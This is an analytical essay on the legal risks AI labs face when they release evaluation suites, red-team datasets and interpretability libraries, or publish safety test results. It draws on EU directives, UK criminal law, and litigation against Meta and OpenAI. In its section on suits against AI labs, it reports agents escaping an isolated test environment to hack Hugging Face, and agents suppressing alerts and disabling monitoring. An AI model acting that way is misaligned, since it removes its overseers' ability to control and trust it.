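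A license could also make users pay for the claims they cause. The Apache license, another common choice, requires this in one narrow case. Anyone who passes on the software with their own warranty must protect the original contributors from claims that result from that warranty. Mitchell (2023), in *Bottomley Indemnity Developers*, says he has never seen or heard of anyone enforcing this clause, and that it may not apply when a new law, rather than a vendor's warranty, creates the liability. The MIT license has no such clause.

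### Whether a court has ever held a contributor liable

A web search found no ruling in any country that held an open-source contributor liable for a defect. A thorough search of case-law databases might still find one, and neither search would reveal private settlements. In *Questioning the Conventional Wisdom on Liability and Open Source Software*, Meyers and Gibert (2024) estimate that people have distributed at least hundreds of malicious open-source packages, and they know of no legal case against anyone linked to them. This is partly because many of those people are hard to identify, whereas an AI lab is easy to find and can afford to pay damages.

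In the nearest case, a company called Tulip Trading said it had lost access to a fortune in cryptocurrency, and sued the developers of the Bitcoin software in London for refusing to write code to restore it. According to the FSFE's *Are Free Software developers at risk?*, the High Court decided that the developers owed the company no such duty. It described them as a "fluctuating body of individuals" who could not realistically be responsible for the software forever. An appeal court then allowed the case to go to trial, but the company dropped it in 2024, so no judge settled whether the developers had a duty to help.

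The case is a poor guide to claims over physical injury, because the company had lost only money, and courts are slower to impose a duty of care for purely financial losses. But a lawsuit can be expensive even if the defendant doesn't lose. The Free & Open Source Defense Fund, which raised money for developers facing what appears to be the same lawsuit, reported costs of over $700,000 before any trial.

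Defense costs alone would not have stopped the release of the evaluation suite in the previous section. If the lab had a 4% chance of being sued, always won and spent $700,000 on each case, releasing the suite would add $28,000 to its expected legal costs, compared with the $600,000 the suite was worth to it before legal costs. The lab would withhold the suite only if it thought it might lose a large case, and no contributor is known to have lost one. A $700,000 defense could still ruin a volunteer or small nonprofit.

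### The new European product liability rules

European law is about to make product claims over software easier. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products put on the market after December 8, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers are liable for harm caused by a defective product even if they were not at fault. The new definition of a product includes software and AI systems. The rules cover injuries to people, certain damage to property and the loss of personal files, but ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that they do not cover money a customer loses because of an AI agent's bad decision. Only individuals can claim, so the patient could use the directive but the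 hospital could not.

The directive would help the patient. A manufacturer cannot use a license to limit what it owes an injured person. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* also describes new rules on access to evidence, and presumptions that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. They matter for AI because a court can apply them when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

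However, the directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". Uploading code to a public repository does not by itself count as commercial. If a company builds such code into a product it sells, a person injured by the product can sue the company but not the volunteers who wrote the code.

The exclusion does not automatically cover a free tool from a company, because under the directive a product can be supplied commercially even if nobody pays for it. The recitals, which are introductory notes that guide courts, give two clear signs that free and open-source software is being supplied commercially. The supplier charges a price, or it collects personal data for any purpose except the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The recitals also presume that nonprofits are usually not acting commercially.

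A lab that posts a suite online, charges nothing, collects no data and sells no related service probably falls within the exclusion. The answer is less clear if the suite works only with the lab's paid models, or if the lab's sales team uses it to win hospital customers. Complementary sales were the weakest business reason for sharing safety tools, which makes the exclusion easier to claim. But the more a lab earns from a free tool, the harder it is to call the release noncommercial. The exclusion is easier to claim for Petri under Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, than it was under Anthropic, although Anthropic said it made the transfer for independence and did not mention liability.

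Even if a court decided that the release was commercial, the lab could argue that the suite was not a product. The recitals exclude information from what counts as a product, including the content of media files and e-books, and also exclude "mere source code". A red-team dataset is therefore probably not a product. Petri and similar tools reach users as readable Python code, so the tools' owners could make the same argument, but a court may not accept it for code that the hospital ran. The patient would also have to show that a test with a scoring bug is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts have no experience applying that standard to tests.

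The directive may also discourage maintenance. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that a manufacturer can be liable for faulty updates, and for failing to provide security updates, as long as it controls the software. A lab that expected the directive to apply could reduce its exposure by giving up control of a tool or by uploading it once and leaving it alone, even though most users would be better off if the lab kept fixing it.

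### How many countries are ready

All 27 EU member states must pass national laws implementing the revised Product Liability Directive by December 9, 2026. In June, only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Several countries have made progress since then, but not all will meet the deadline. Germany's new law applies to apps, software and AI systems from December 9, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria finished consulting on its draft on November 12, but Januschewsky found on December 4 that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. CMS's *Transposition Time* adds that Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, although it is outside the EU.

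People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. An Austrian patient would therefore have to use the older national law until Austria's parliament adopts the new rules, while a German patient with the same injury could already use them. Judges in a country that has missed the deadline should interpret the old law in line with the directive, but only as far as the old law's wording allows.

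The directive leaves ordinary negligence law to each country. The European Commission proposed separate rules to help victims of AI prove fault, but abandoned them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 over whether to bring AI liability rules back. A lab planning a release in Europe therefore faces national laws that are still changing, and no court has yet decided what counts as commercial.

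### Open-source stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products, which regulators enforce. It does not compensate victims. Before the EU adopted it, the Linux developer James Bottomley argued on his Hansen Partnership blog that it would make developers liable whatever their licenses said. The final version has lighter rules for noncommercial projects. It also created a category called the open-source software steward, which is an organization, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for free software intended for commercial use. Foundations are the usual example.

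A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report certain security problems, but regulators cannot fine it for breaking these rules. Manufacturers have heavier duties and face fines. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Most of the act's other requirements apply from December 2027.

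Meridian Labs could qualify as a steward, since it maintains Petri and companies use Petri in their work. A lab that maintains its own free tool could also qualify, because businesses can be stewards as long as they do not make money from the software itself. The act is about security, so the unit error in the hospital's test would not violate it. A sandbox flaw that let a model escape onto the tester's computer is much closer to what the act covers. Under this act, labs that share evaluation software therefore have more reason to worry about flaws in its sandbox than about errors in its scores.

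### When the dataset itself is unlawful

A red-team dataset raises different problems, because it can work as intended and still contain material that is illegal for anyone to possess or publish.

Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case. In the United States it is illegal to deliberately generate such images with AI, even to test a model's safeguards. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that developers either test with harmless substitutes or don't test at all. One substitute is to test whether an image model can combine two innocent ideas that it never saw together in training. The researchers trained small models on separate pictures of blond people and of people in glasses, and the models could then draw blond people in glasses. The result suggests that a model might combine children with adult pornography in the same way, but it cannot establish what a particular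 commercial model will do.

No standard evaluation dataset for this material exists, because most people cannot legally access what it would contain. This is the strongest example of the law preventing the release of a shared safety resource. Kale and colleagues call the restrictions "ethical and necessary", since copies of the images harm the children in them again. So instead of asking for public datasets, they look for ways to let vetted organizations test under supervision.

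A text-only dataset can also create criminal liability. In England and Wales, it has been a crime since 2015 to possess an item containing advice about sexually abusing children. A red-team dataset would fit that description if it included a model's replies on how to groom a child. The law has a defense for people with a legitimate reason, but the lab and everyone who downloaded the dataset would each have to prove that they had one.

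Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* goes further by making it a crime to make, possess or supply a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and a company's managers can be guilty along with the company if they consented to the offense. The definition of a thing includes "information in electronic form". Read literally, this could cover a collection of prompts written to make an image model produce abuse images. The government says in its factsheet on the act that the offense is for offenders who adapt models to produce this material and will not criminalize AI developers. But a court would not have to follow the factsheet, and a cautious lawyer would keep such prompts out of any public release. The offense is not yet in force, according to the official text.

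Liability for distributing instructions for making weapons more often depends on intent. US federal law makes it a crime to distribute instructions for making explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the distributor intends them to help with a violent crime or knows that the recipient plans one. A lab that publishes red-team data to improve defenses has no such intent. British terrorism law is stricter in one respect, because merely collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be an offense unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Safety research may well count as one, but the excuse would be weaker if the lab put the information on a public website than if it kept it on a secured computer.

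Victims could also sue if someone used the dataset to commit a crime. Such a suit would be hard to win because the harm usually depends on the criminal's own decision, and because American law strongly protects the publication of information. One exception is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. No AI lab is likely to concede that about its red-team data, so the ruling gives little support to a suit against one.

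Personal data is a less dramatic problem but could affect many more datasets. People trying to break a model may type in real names, and the model may answer with real addresses or false accusations. Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, people whose data a lab publishes unlawfully can claim compensation, including for distress, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. The lab can take the file down after a complaint, but it can't recall copies others have downloaded. Removing personal details before release lowers the risk.

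### New protection for authorized testers

Britain has started to create an exception for people who test whether AI models can generate abuse images. In November 2025, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) that the law blocked companies from this testing or exposed them to significant legal risk, so developers could not check whether their safeguards worked. The government originally planned to cover only child abuse images, but extended the plan to extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming.

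The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers write regulations that give authorized testers a defense to the relevant crimes. Ministers can set conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorization, and the regulations can include fines for anyone who breaks the conditions. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The power to write the regulations took effect on June 29, 2026. In November, *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine et al., 2026) reported that the government was still putting the defense into practice.

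The defense applies to activities during testing or in connection with it. Authorized testers may eventually be able to exchange material with each other if the regulations allow it. But nothing in the act suggests that the defense would cover a tester who posted a dataset of abuse prompts and images for anyone to download.

Mai and colleagues found no equivalent exemption for testers in US federal or state law, although several states have recently passed laws against AI tools for making abuse images. Texas prohibits systems whose sole purpose is to produce such material, while Tennessee's law depends on what the maker designed the tool to do. Minnesota restricts services that "nudify" pictures of identifiable people, whatever the service's purpose, but exempts those that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user.

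Some proposals would protect American testers. Stanford researchers have urged Congress to let technology companies test their models for child sexual abuse images without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states for a "good-faith CSAM [child sexual abuse material] prevention safe harbor". A Senate bill described in the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training* would legally protect companies that follow guidelines for keeping this material out of training data. The bill would help developers clean their data, which is different from testing a finished model.

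### Which resources are most exposed

Red-team datasets carry the greatest direct legal risk because releasing some of them could be a crime. A prosecutor does not need to prove a defect or an injury to a user, and a license is no defense to a criminal charge. The risk varies a lot with the content. Prompts that trick a chatbot into swearing carry less legal risk than almost any software, while working bomb instructions or sexual content about children could bring charges against the lab and the people who download them.

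Evaluation suites come second. For a claim to succeed, someone must have relied on the test, the test must have failed, and a court must blame the test's developer for harm that other organizations had a better chance to prevent. Europe's new rules make such a claim somewhat easier to win if the release counts as commercial. Suites that test for dangerous abilities rank closer to the red-team datasets.

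Interpretability libraries are the least exposed to legal claims. They contain no attack prompts, and a user has to do a lot of skilled work before a library could contribute to an injury. Someone might use a library to disable an open model's refusals, but the author did not make it for that purpose, and purpose matters under the British, Texan and Tennessean laws. Minnesota's law does not depend on purpose, but its exemption for tools that demand technical skill would probably protect a library.

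The previous section used an invented marginal legal cost of $800,000 for both the evaluation suite and the red-team dataset. That looks too high for an ordinary suite, because no contributor is known to have lost a case over a defect. A dollar figure doesn't capture the risk of a dataset with criminal content well, because a lab cannot buy insurance against an employee's prison sentence. The lab's lawyers will insist on removing the material, however useful it might be to other testers.

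## Safety tests as evidence against the lab that ran them

The hospital's patient in the earlier example blamed a faulty test. Most people who sue AI labs blame a model instead, and an accurate test of that model may be their best evidence. Suppose a lab tests its chatbot on 1,000 conversations about self-harm and finds that it gives dangerous answers in 30 of them. The lab now knows where the chatbot needs work, but it also has a record that a bereaved family's lawyers would want to show a jury. Whether this gives the lab a reason not to share the record depends on whether those lawyers could have obtained it anyway.

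### How a test result helps the other side

A safety test result can show that the lab knew about a danger. Someone suing for negligence has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a lab can hardly deny foreseeing something its own staff measured. That knowledge also supports a claim that the lab should have warned its users, and it can lead to punitive damages, which a jury adds to punish the defendant rather than to compensate the victim. The result's effect on the case depends largely on what the lab did next. If the lab reduced the 30 dangerous answers to one before launch, the test record would help its defense.

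A test can also show that a safer practice was available. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats were towing coal barges in 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed the weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable because a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". By the same reasoning, a court could find a lab careless for skipping a cheap, effective safety test that most of its competitors also skip.

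Courts ask a similar question about how a company designed its product. In many American states, the injured person must identify a reasonable alternative design, a practical change that would have reduced the danger without spoiling the product. California is easier on plaintiffs, because once they show that the design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Under either rule, a lab's own experiments could decide the case. A lab might have compared two versions of its chatbot, found that one gave far fewer dangerous answers and was almost as useful, and released the other because users spent more time with it. The plaintiff's lawyers could then use the safer version the lab had already built as their alternative design.

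Finally, a test result can contradict what the lab told the public. If the lab advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers but its tests showed otherwise, a state could sue under its consumer protection law. These laws often let a state collect a penalty for each violation without proving that anyone was injured, so the total can grow quickly.

### What two juries did with Meta's research

Lawsuits over harm to young people on social media show how juries respond to a company's internal research. On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. It ordered the company to pay $375 million, which the New Mexico Department of Justice says was the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations.

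A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and running their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, had argued that their features got her addicted as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The sum was tiny for the two companies, but thousands of similar cases were pending. In the Harvard Gazette's *Social media firms lost two bellwether cases, but future remains unclear*, the law professor Glenn Cohen expected the companies to appeal and thought the plaintiffs' lawyers had probably chosen an unusually strong case to try first.

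The New Mexico case relied mainly on knowledge and contradiction, while the Los Angeles case relied on knowledge and the possibility of a safer design. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes features such as endless scrolling and the timing of notifications as engineering choices that Meta could have made differently. In both cases, judges allowed the claims to proceed despite Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. That gave the plaintiffs access to discovery, "where the cases were won", according to the Stanford article. The New Mexico jury saw internal documents and warnings from employees that Meta had disregarded.

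Keeping the research private had not protected Meta, and may have made things worse. The New Mexico jurors decided that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms (Fortune, 2026). In August the judge in that case ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning that they harmed the community, and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million toward repairing the harm. That brought the total to $942 million, less than 2% of Meta's annual profit. But later that month Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle with nearly every other state (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states*).

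The comparison with AI labs is imperfect. Meta was studying users who had already been harmed, whereas a lab often tests a model before release, when it can still fix any faults it finds.

### Can lawyers tell researchers what to remove?

A company that fears its own research could be used against it in court may ask lawyers to review it. Conversations with lawyers are usually privileged, but not if the client is using the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court applied this "crime-fraud exception" to four Meta documents in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms*.

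The documents were conversations between Meta researchers from November 2022 to July 2023, when the company already faced a large group of lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In two, the researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. Another described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research into harm to teenagers' mental health. The last was about a presentation to executives on the harmful content teenagers saw. Williams noted that the lawyers had used words such as "remove," "block" and "limit."

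Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents within a week. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed legal advice to obscure its liability, and she considered this misconduct serious enough for the exception to apply. She said in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had done so. Meta called the conversations routine and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

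Williams sided with Meta on one point, rejecting the District's argument that Meta gave up its privilege when an executive publicly denied that the company buried unwelcome research. Williams reasoned that the executive had not revealed any particular legal advice and that Meta had not made the statement to gain an advantage in court. By this reasoning, a lab can publish its safety findings without exposing everything its lawyers said about them.

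In January 2026 a federal judge in California reached the opposite conclusion about the same four documents. The judge reasoned that nobody had destroyed evidence if the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed and Meta produced them. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) goes through the ruling document by document. Meta had already handed over seven versions of one study, and the judge ordered it to produce earlier drafts too. The lawyers' advice stayed secret, but the plaintiffs could compare the drafts to see what had changed. The judge left room to reconsider if the earlier versions turned out not to exist.

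A state judge in Los Angeles ruled much the same way three days later. In that court, lawyers' advice on the direction of research, or on whether to publish it, is privileged as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in court. But the other side may discuss the research itself and point out that the company did not publish it. So a company that keeps a finding private may have to explain that decision to a jury.

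Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to overrule Williams before the case continued. The court refused on July 16, 2026, because it did not find the "clear and indisputable" error required for such an early intervention. The refusal did not endorse Williams's reasoning. The District of Columbia joined the August settlement, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026), so the appeals court will probably never review her order in full.

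The question came up again in the federal trial shortly before that settlement. A former Meta researcher was due to testify that the company's lawyers had pressed him to change his findings. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that, in her view, a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice and therefore not privileged, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She planned to assess each communication separately, and protected one document that consisted entirely of legal opinion. She gave the example of a lawyer who has a researcher rewrite report "A" as "A1". Even if the instruction is privileged, she said, the researcher can generally tell the jury what was in A.

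An AI lab would gain little by routing ordinary safety tests through its legal department. A judge may decide that the lawyers were giving business advice, and even if their messages are privileged, the test results generally are not.

### The Chamber of Commerce's objection

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and NetChoice, a trade association of online companies, supported Meta's appeal. In the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), they argue that Williams's reasoning could remove the privilege from everyday legal advice. Lawyers routinely tell employees to avoid writing "this is negligence" in an email and to make clear when they are only speculating. Such advice makes a company harder to sue, so a judge could say it "obfuscates" liability, even though nobody has hidden anything.

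The Chamber expects companies to respond by asking for less legal advice and censoring themselves more. A manager who cannot be sure that a conversation with a lawyer will stay confidential may decide not to have it. Plaintiffs would also have a reason to allege fraud more often, since the allegation might give them access to the company's legal files. The cost of fighting over privilege could push companies to settle weak claims against them.

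The District's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, defended Williams's ruling. Williams herself answered this kind of objection by saying that the law protects conversations between lawyers and clients partly so that lawyers can talk their clients out of misconduct, and that the protection has no purpose if the lawyer is helping with the misconduct. Gonzalez Rogers replied more narrowly in her courtroom that lawyers "cannot shield business advice even when it involves risk."

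The Chamber has a point that the word "obfuscate" is vague enough to cover a lot of honest editing. The federal judge avoids this problem by asking whether the original documents still exist. But the Chamber's brief is about legal advice, and it contains no data showing that companies do less research after rulings like this one. The California judges who protected the advice still let plaintiffs use the research, so even if every judge agreed with the Chamber, a lab that ran a test with damaging results would face nearly the same evidence in court.

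Self-censorship is the more serious concern for safety work. An engineer who has heard about these cases may report a worrying result by phone instead of writing it down. The lab's staff, and any outsiders it later shared its records with, would then have less to learn from.

### What the suits against AI labs cite

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a July incident in which its agents escaped a testing environment that OpenAI intended to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses OpenAI's safety statements as evidence against it. Bonta argues that the company foresaw the danger, since it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He also argues that it misled the public by promising robust monitoring and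 secure test environments while failing to follow its own policies.

Bonta also used findings OpenAI had published about itself, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He cited an October report that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a research report that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

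This is the clearest example so far of a state using a lab's published safety findings against it. A cautious lawyer at another lab might well conclude that OpenAI should have published less. But OpenAI could not have kept the central event quiet, because it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. One of the most damaging figures in the complaint, that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, came from what the company told Bonta's office. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding too much, saying it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

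The state is asking for changes to OpenAI's practices, the profits from unfair competition, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation, according to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong. If a court found as many violations as the New Mexico jury did, the penalties would total $187.5 million.

Eight other states had sued OpenAI on October 14: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence. The safety claim at issue is broad. Iowa's attorney general said in a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while it does these things. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young people and would keep adding to them.

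Vinyas compared California's suit with those brought by the eight states, by Florida and by Texas. Most of the others cite the rogue agents mainly to argue that OpenAI deceived ChatGPT's users by hiding the incidents and their safety implications. Most also call unsafe testing an unfair practice in itself, so a lab could face liability for running a dangerous test carelessly even if it published nothing about it. Some of the remedies sought would require OpenAI to disclose incidents, and others would stop it from evaluating or developing new models until outsiders had verified its safeguards.

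Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June, focuses partly on a lack of testing. The state alleges that OpenAI evaluated its GPT-4o model in one week, and that chief executive Sam Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state also alleges that OpenAI's preparedness team later called the process "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it." So a lab can't avoid lawsuits by testing less. If these allegations are true, a longer evaluation would have been OpenAI's best defense against them.

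In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the safety records came from monitoring a real user and did not depend on any published evaluation. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, blame his conversations with ChatGPT. They allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that his decline followed a pattern that "OpenAI's own systems tracked but never stopped." Their lawyers said that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. These flags are stronger evidence of knowledge than a system card would be, because they concern the person who died.

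Other plaintiffs have cited labs' research and warnings. On November 12 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop what they consider reckless development. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they quote a Google DeepMind paper warning that AI could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity." DeepMind wrote the paper to explain how it hoped to prevent such harms.

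The nonprofits also quote Anthropic's amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, which warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than the entire insurance industry could cover. The warning is about insurance rather than Anthropic's system cards or tests. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, so a lab preparing to sell shares cannot avoid creating this kind of evidence by keeping quiet. Once the shares are sold, investors can also sue over losses caused by misleading statements, which could include an overly optimistic account of a safety test.

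Even favorable publications can hurt a lab in court. An insurer, Nippon Life, is suing OpenAI in a case about whether ChatGPT practiced law without a license. The Stanford article argues that OpenAI will struggle to use one possible defense, that it is a neutral carrier of other people's content, because its system card describes in detail how it shapes the model's answers. The damage seems limited, though, since OpenAI could hardly deny that it trains its models.

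A published safety plan creates a more direct risk. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which bans misleading statements about following such plans. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's plan called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI had released one without them. OpenAI said the group had misread the plan but admitted the wording was ambiguous. Labs may respond to complaints like this by making vaguer promises, which would tell outsiders less about how they test.

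None of these allegations depends on a lab having released an evaluation suite, a red-team dataset or an interpretability library. The plaintiffs cite incidents, research findings, internal records and promises. Judging by these suits so far, labs have more reason to worry about what they say than about releasing tools.

### How much risk comes from publishing the results

Since discovery can reach private tests, a lab takes on much of the legal risk when it runs a test, and publishing the results adds less than it might seem. A simple calculation can separate the two. Suppose that:

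- *s* is the chance that someone sues if the lab keeps its results private, and *t* is the chance if it publishes them.
- *C* is what a suit costs the lab if the results never come up.
- *E* is the extra cost if they do.
- *d* is the chance that discovery brings out private results once there is a suit.

The expected cost is *s*(*C* + *dE*) if the lab keeps the results private and *t*(*C* + *E*) if it publishes them. The difference is the marginal legal cost of publishing:

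marginal legal cost = *s*(1 − *d*)*E* + (*t* − *s*)(*C* + *E*)

The first term covers cases in which the lab's opponents would never have found the results without publication. The second covers the additional suits that publication provokes. Both terms would be zero if discovery always uncovered the results and publication provoked no suits.

With invented numbers, suppose a suit costs the lab $20 million if the plaintiff doesn't have the test results and $70 million if the plaintiff does. Suppose also that plaintiffs obtain unpublished results through discovery 90% of the time, and that publishing the results raises the chance of a suit from 10% to 12%.

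| What the lab does | Chance of a suit | Average cost of a suit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not run the test | 10% | $20 million | $2 million |
| Runs it and keeps the results private | 10% | $65 million | $6.5 million |
| Runs it and publishes the results | 12% | $70 million | $8.4 million |

Running the test adds $4.5 million to the lab's expected legal costs, and publishing the results adds another $1.9 million. Only $500,000 of the $1.9 million comes from giving opponents evidence they would otherwise have missed, and the rest comes from additional suits. The table makes testing look worse than it is because it leaves out the possibility that the test helps the lab prevent an accident, and the possibility that a court blames the lab for failing to test. It also covers only bad results, although good results can help a lab defend itself.

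Publishing an unflattering result can even save the lab money. The Meta cases suggest that juries punish companies for hiding what they knew. No one has measured how much concealment adds to a verdict, but if it adds $30 million whenever private results come out, keeping them private costs the lab $9.2 million on average, which is $800,000 more than publishing. With the other numbers unchanged, publishing costs less if concealment adds more than about $21 million.

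It is also uncertain how well discovery works. If it finds private results only half the time, and concealment carries no penalty, the marginal legal cost of publishing roughly doubles to $3.9 million. Discovery can also be slow. In the D.C. case, Meta began handing over documents in January 2024, the fight over the four conversations began in 2025, and the appeals court did not rule until July 2026. Many plaintiffs would settle or run out of money first. Courts can also order both sides to keep documents confidential, which prevents one family's lawyers from passing a lab's test results to the next family. State attorneys general are in a stronger position because they can issue subpoenas before they sue, although Bonta's complaint shows that a company may still withhold information.

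A plaintiff must describe a plausible case before a court allows discovery, and the defendant will usually ask the judge to dismiss the suit at that point. The plaintiff cannot cite private tests they do not know about. A published result can provide the facts needed to survive that request, so publication probably matters most for people whose suits would otherwise fail early.

### What releasing the test adds

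A lab that releases the test itself allows other people to create new evidence. Anyone who can pay for access to a model can run Petri on it, so a plaintiff's expert witness could do so before the suit is filed. The results would carry some weight with a jury if the defendant had written the test, because the lab would have trouble dismissing its own test.

The lab could still dispute how the expert used its test suite. A model may behave differently in a test than in the finished product, and the company may have changed the model since the accident. The lab could also challenge the judge model's scores. Keeping a suite private would make such evidence more expensive but wouldn't prevent it, because the expert could write a new test without the lab's help. Anthropic's large private suite would be expensive to reproduce, while a competent researcher could imitate a short list of questions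 in an afternoon.

A shared test also makes it easy to compare companies. If one chatbot gives dangerous answers in 5% of conversations about self-harm and a competitor's does so in 0.5%, the difference helps someone injured by the first chatbot prove that a safer design was possible. Such a comparison, like the unfavorable Petri result for Grok 4, creates more legal risk for the company that scored badly than for the one that released the test. Labs may therefore be most willing to release tests that their own models pass, which would leave outsiders with fewer tests for the problems a lab has not yet solved.

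A released test can also raise the standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper*, it mattered that the radios were easy to get. A developer would similarly find it hard to justify ignoring a good test that is free, well documented and runs on any model, especially after a government institute has adopted it. A small developer might say that it could not afford to write such a test, but that excuse is weaker if it can download one.

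Releasing a safety test adds less legal risk for the lab that wrote it than for its rivals, because a plaintiff who learned of the test through discovery could already ask why the lab had not run it before launch. Release mostly makes it harder for rivals to excuse not running the test. It could still hurt the lab later if money runs short and it wants to skip the test on a new model, since its earlier practice would be public. Voluntary safety work can also create duties through negligent undertaking, which applies when someone takes on a protective task and performs it carelessly. The plaintiff in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) brings such a claim. A lab that publicly promises to run its test on every model gives plaintiffs more support for this claim than one that only posts the code.

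These effects are strongest for evaluation suites, which are designed to produce comparable scores. Interpretability libraries produce less evidence because outsiders usually need a copy of the model to use them, and the leading commercial labs rarely provide one. When a lab releases a red-team dataset that includes the model's replies, it publishes the results along with the test. The dataset also records attacks the lab knew about. If one of them still works on a new model two years later and someone gets hurt, the plaintiff's lawyers can show the jury the exact prompt and the date the lab published it.

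## How liability rules change the incentive to test and to share

In the invented figures above, running a test added $4.5 million to a lab's expected legal costs, because plaintiffs could use the results. A lab that worried only about lawsuits might skip the test. Yet people often recommend liability to get companies to test more. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), for example, calls it a direct financial incentive to look for risks before release. Liability can have either effect, depending on whether a lab must pay for all the harm it causes, for harm it carelessly failed to prevent, or only for harm from dangers it knew about.

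### When a lab would rather not know

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious flaw, which would cause $50 million of harm if left unfixed. Fixing it costs $2 million, and a test that always detects it costs $500,000. The lab can do nothing, apply the fix without testing, or test and apply the fix only if the test finds the flaw. The last option costs $700,000 on average, which is $500,000 for the test plus a 10% chance of paying $2 million for the fix.

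| What the lab must pay for | Do nothing | Fix without testing | Test first | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harm (strict liability) | $5 million | $2 million | $0.7 million | Test |
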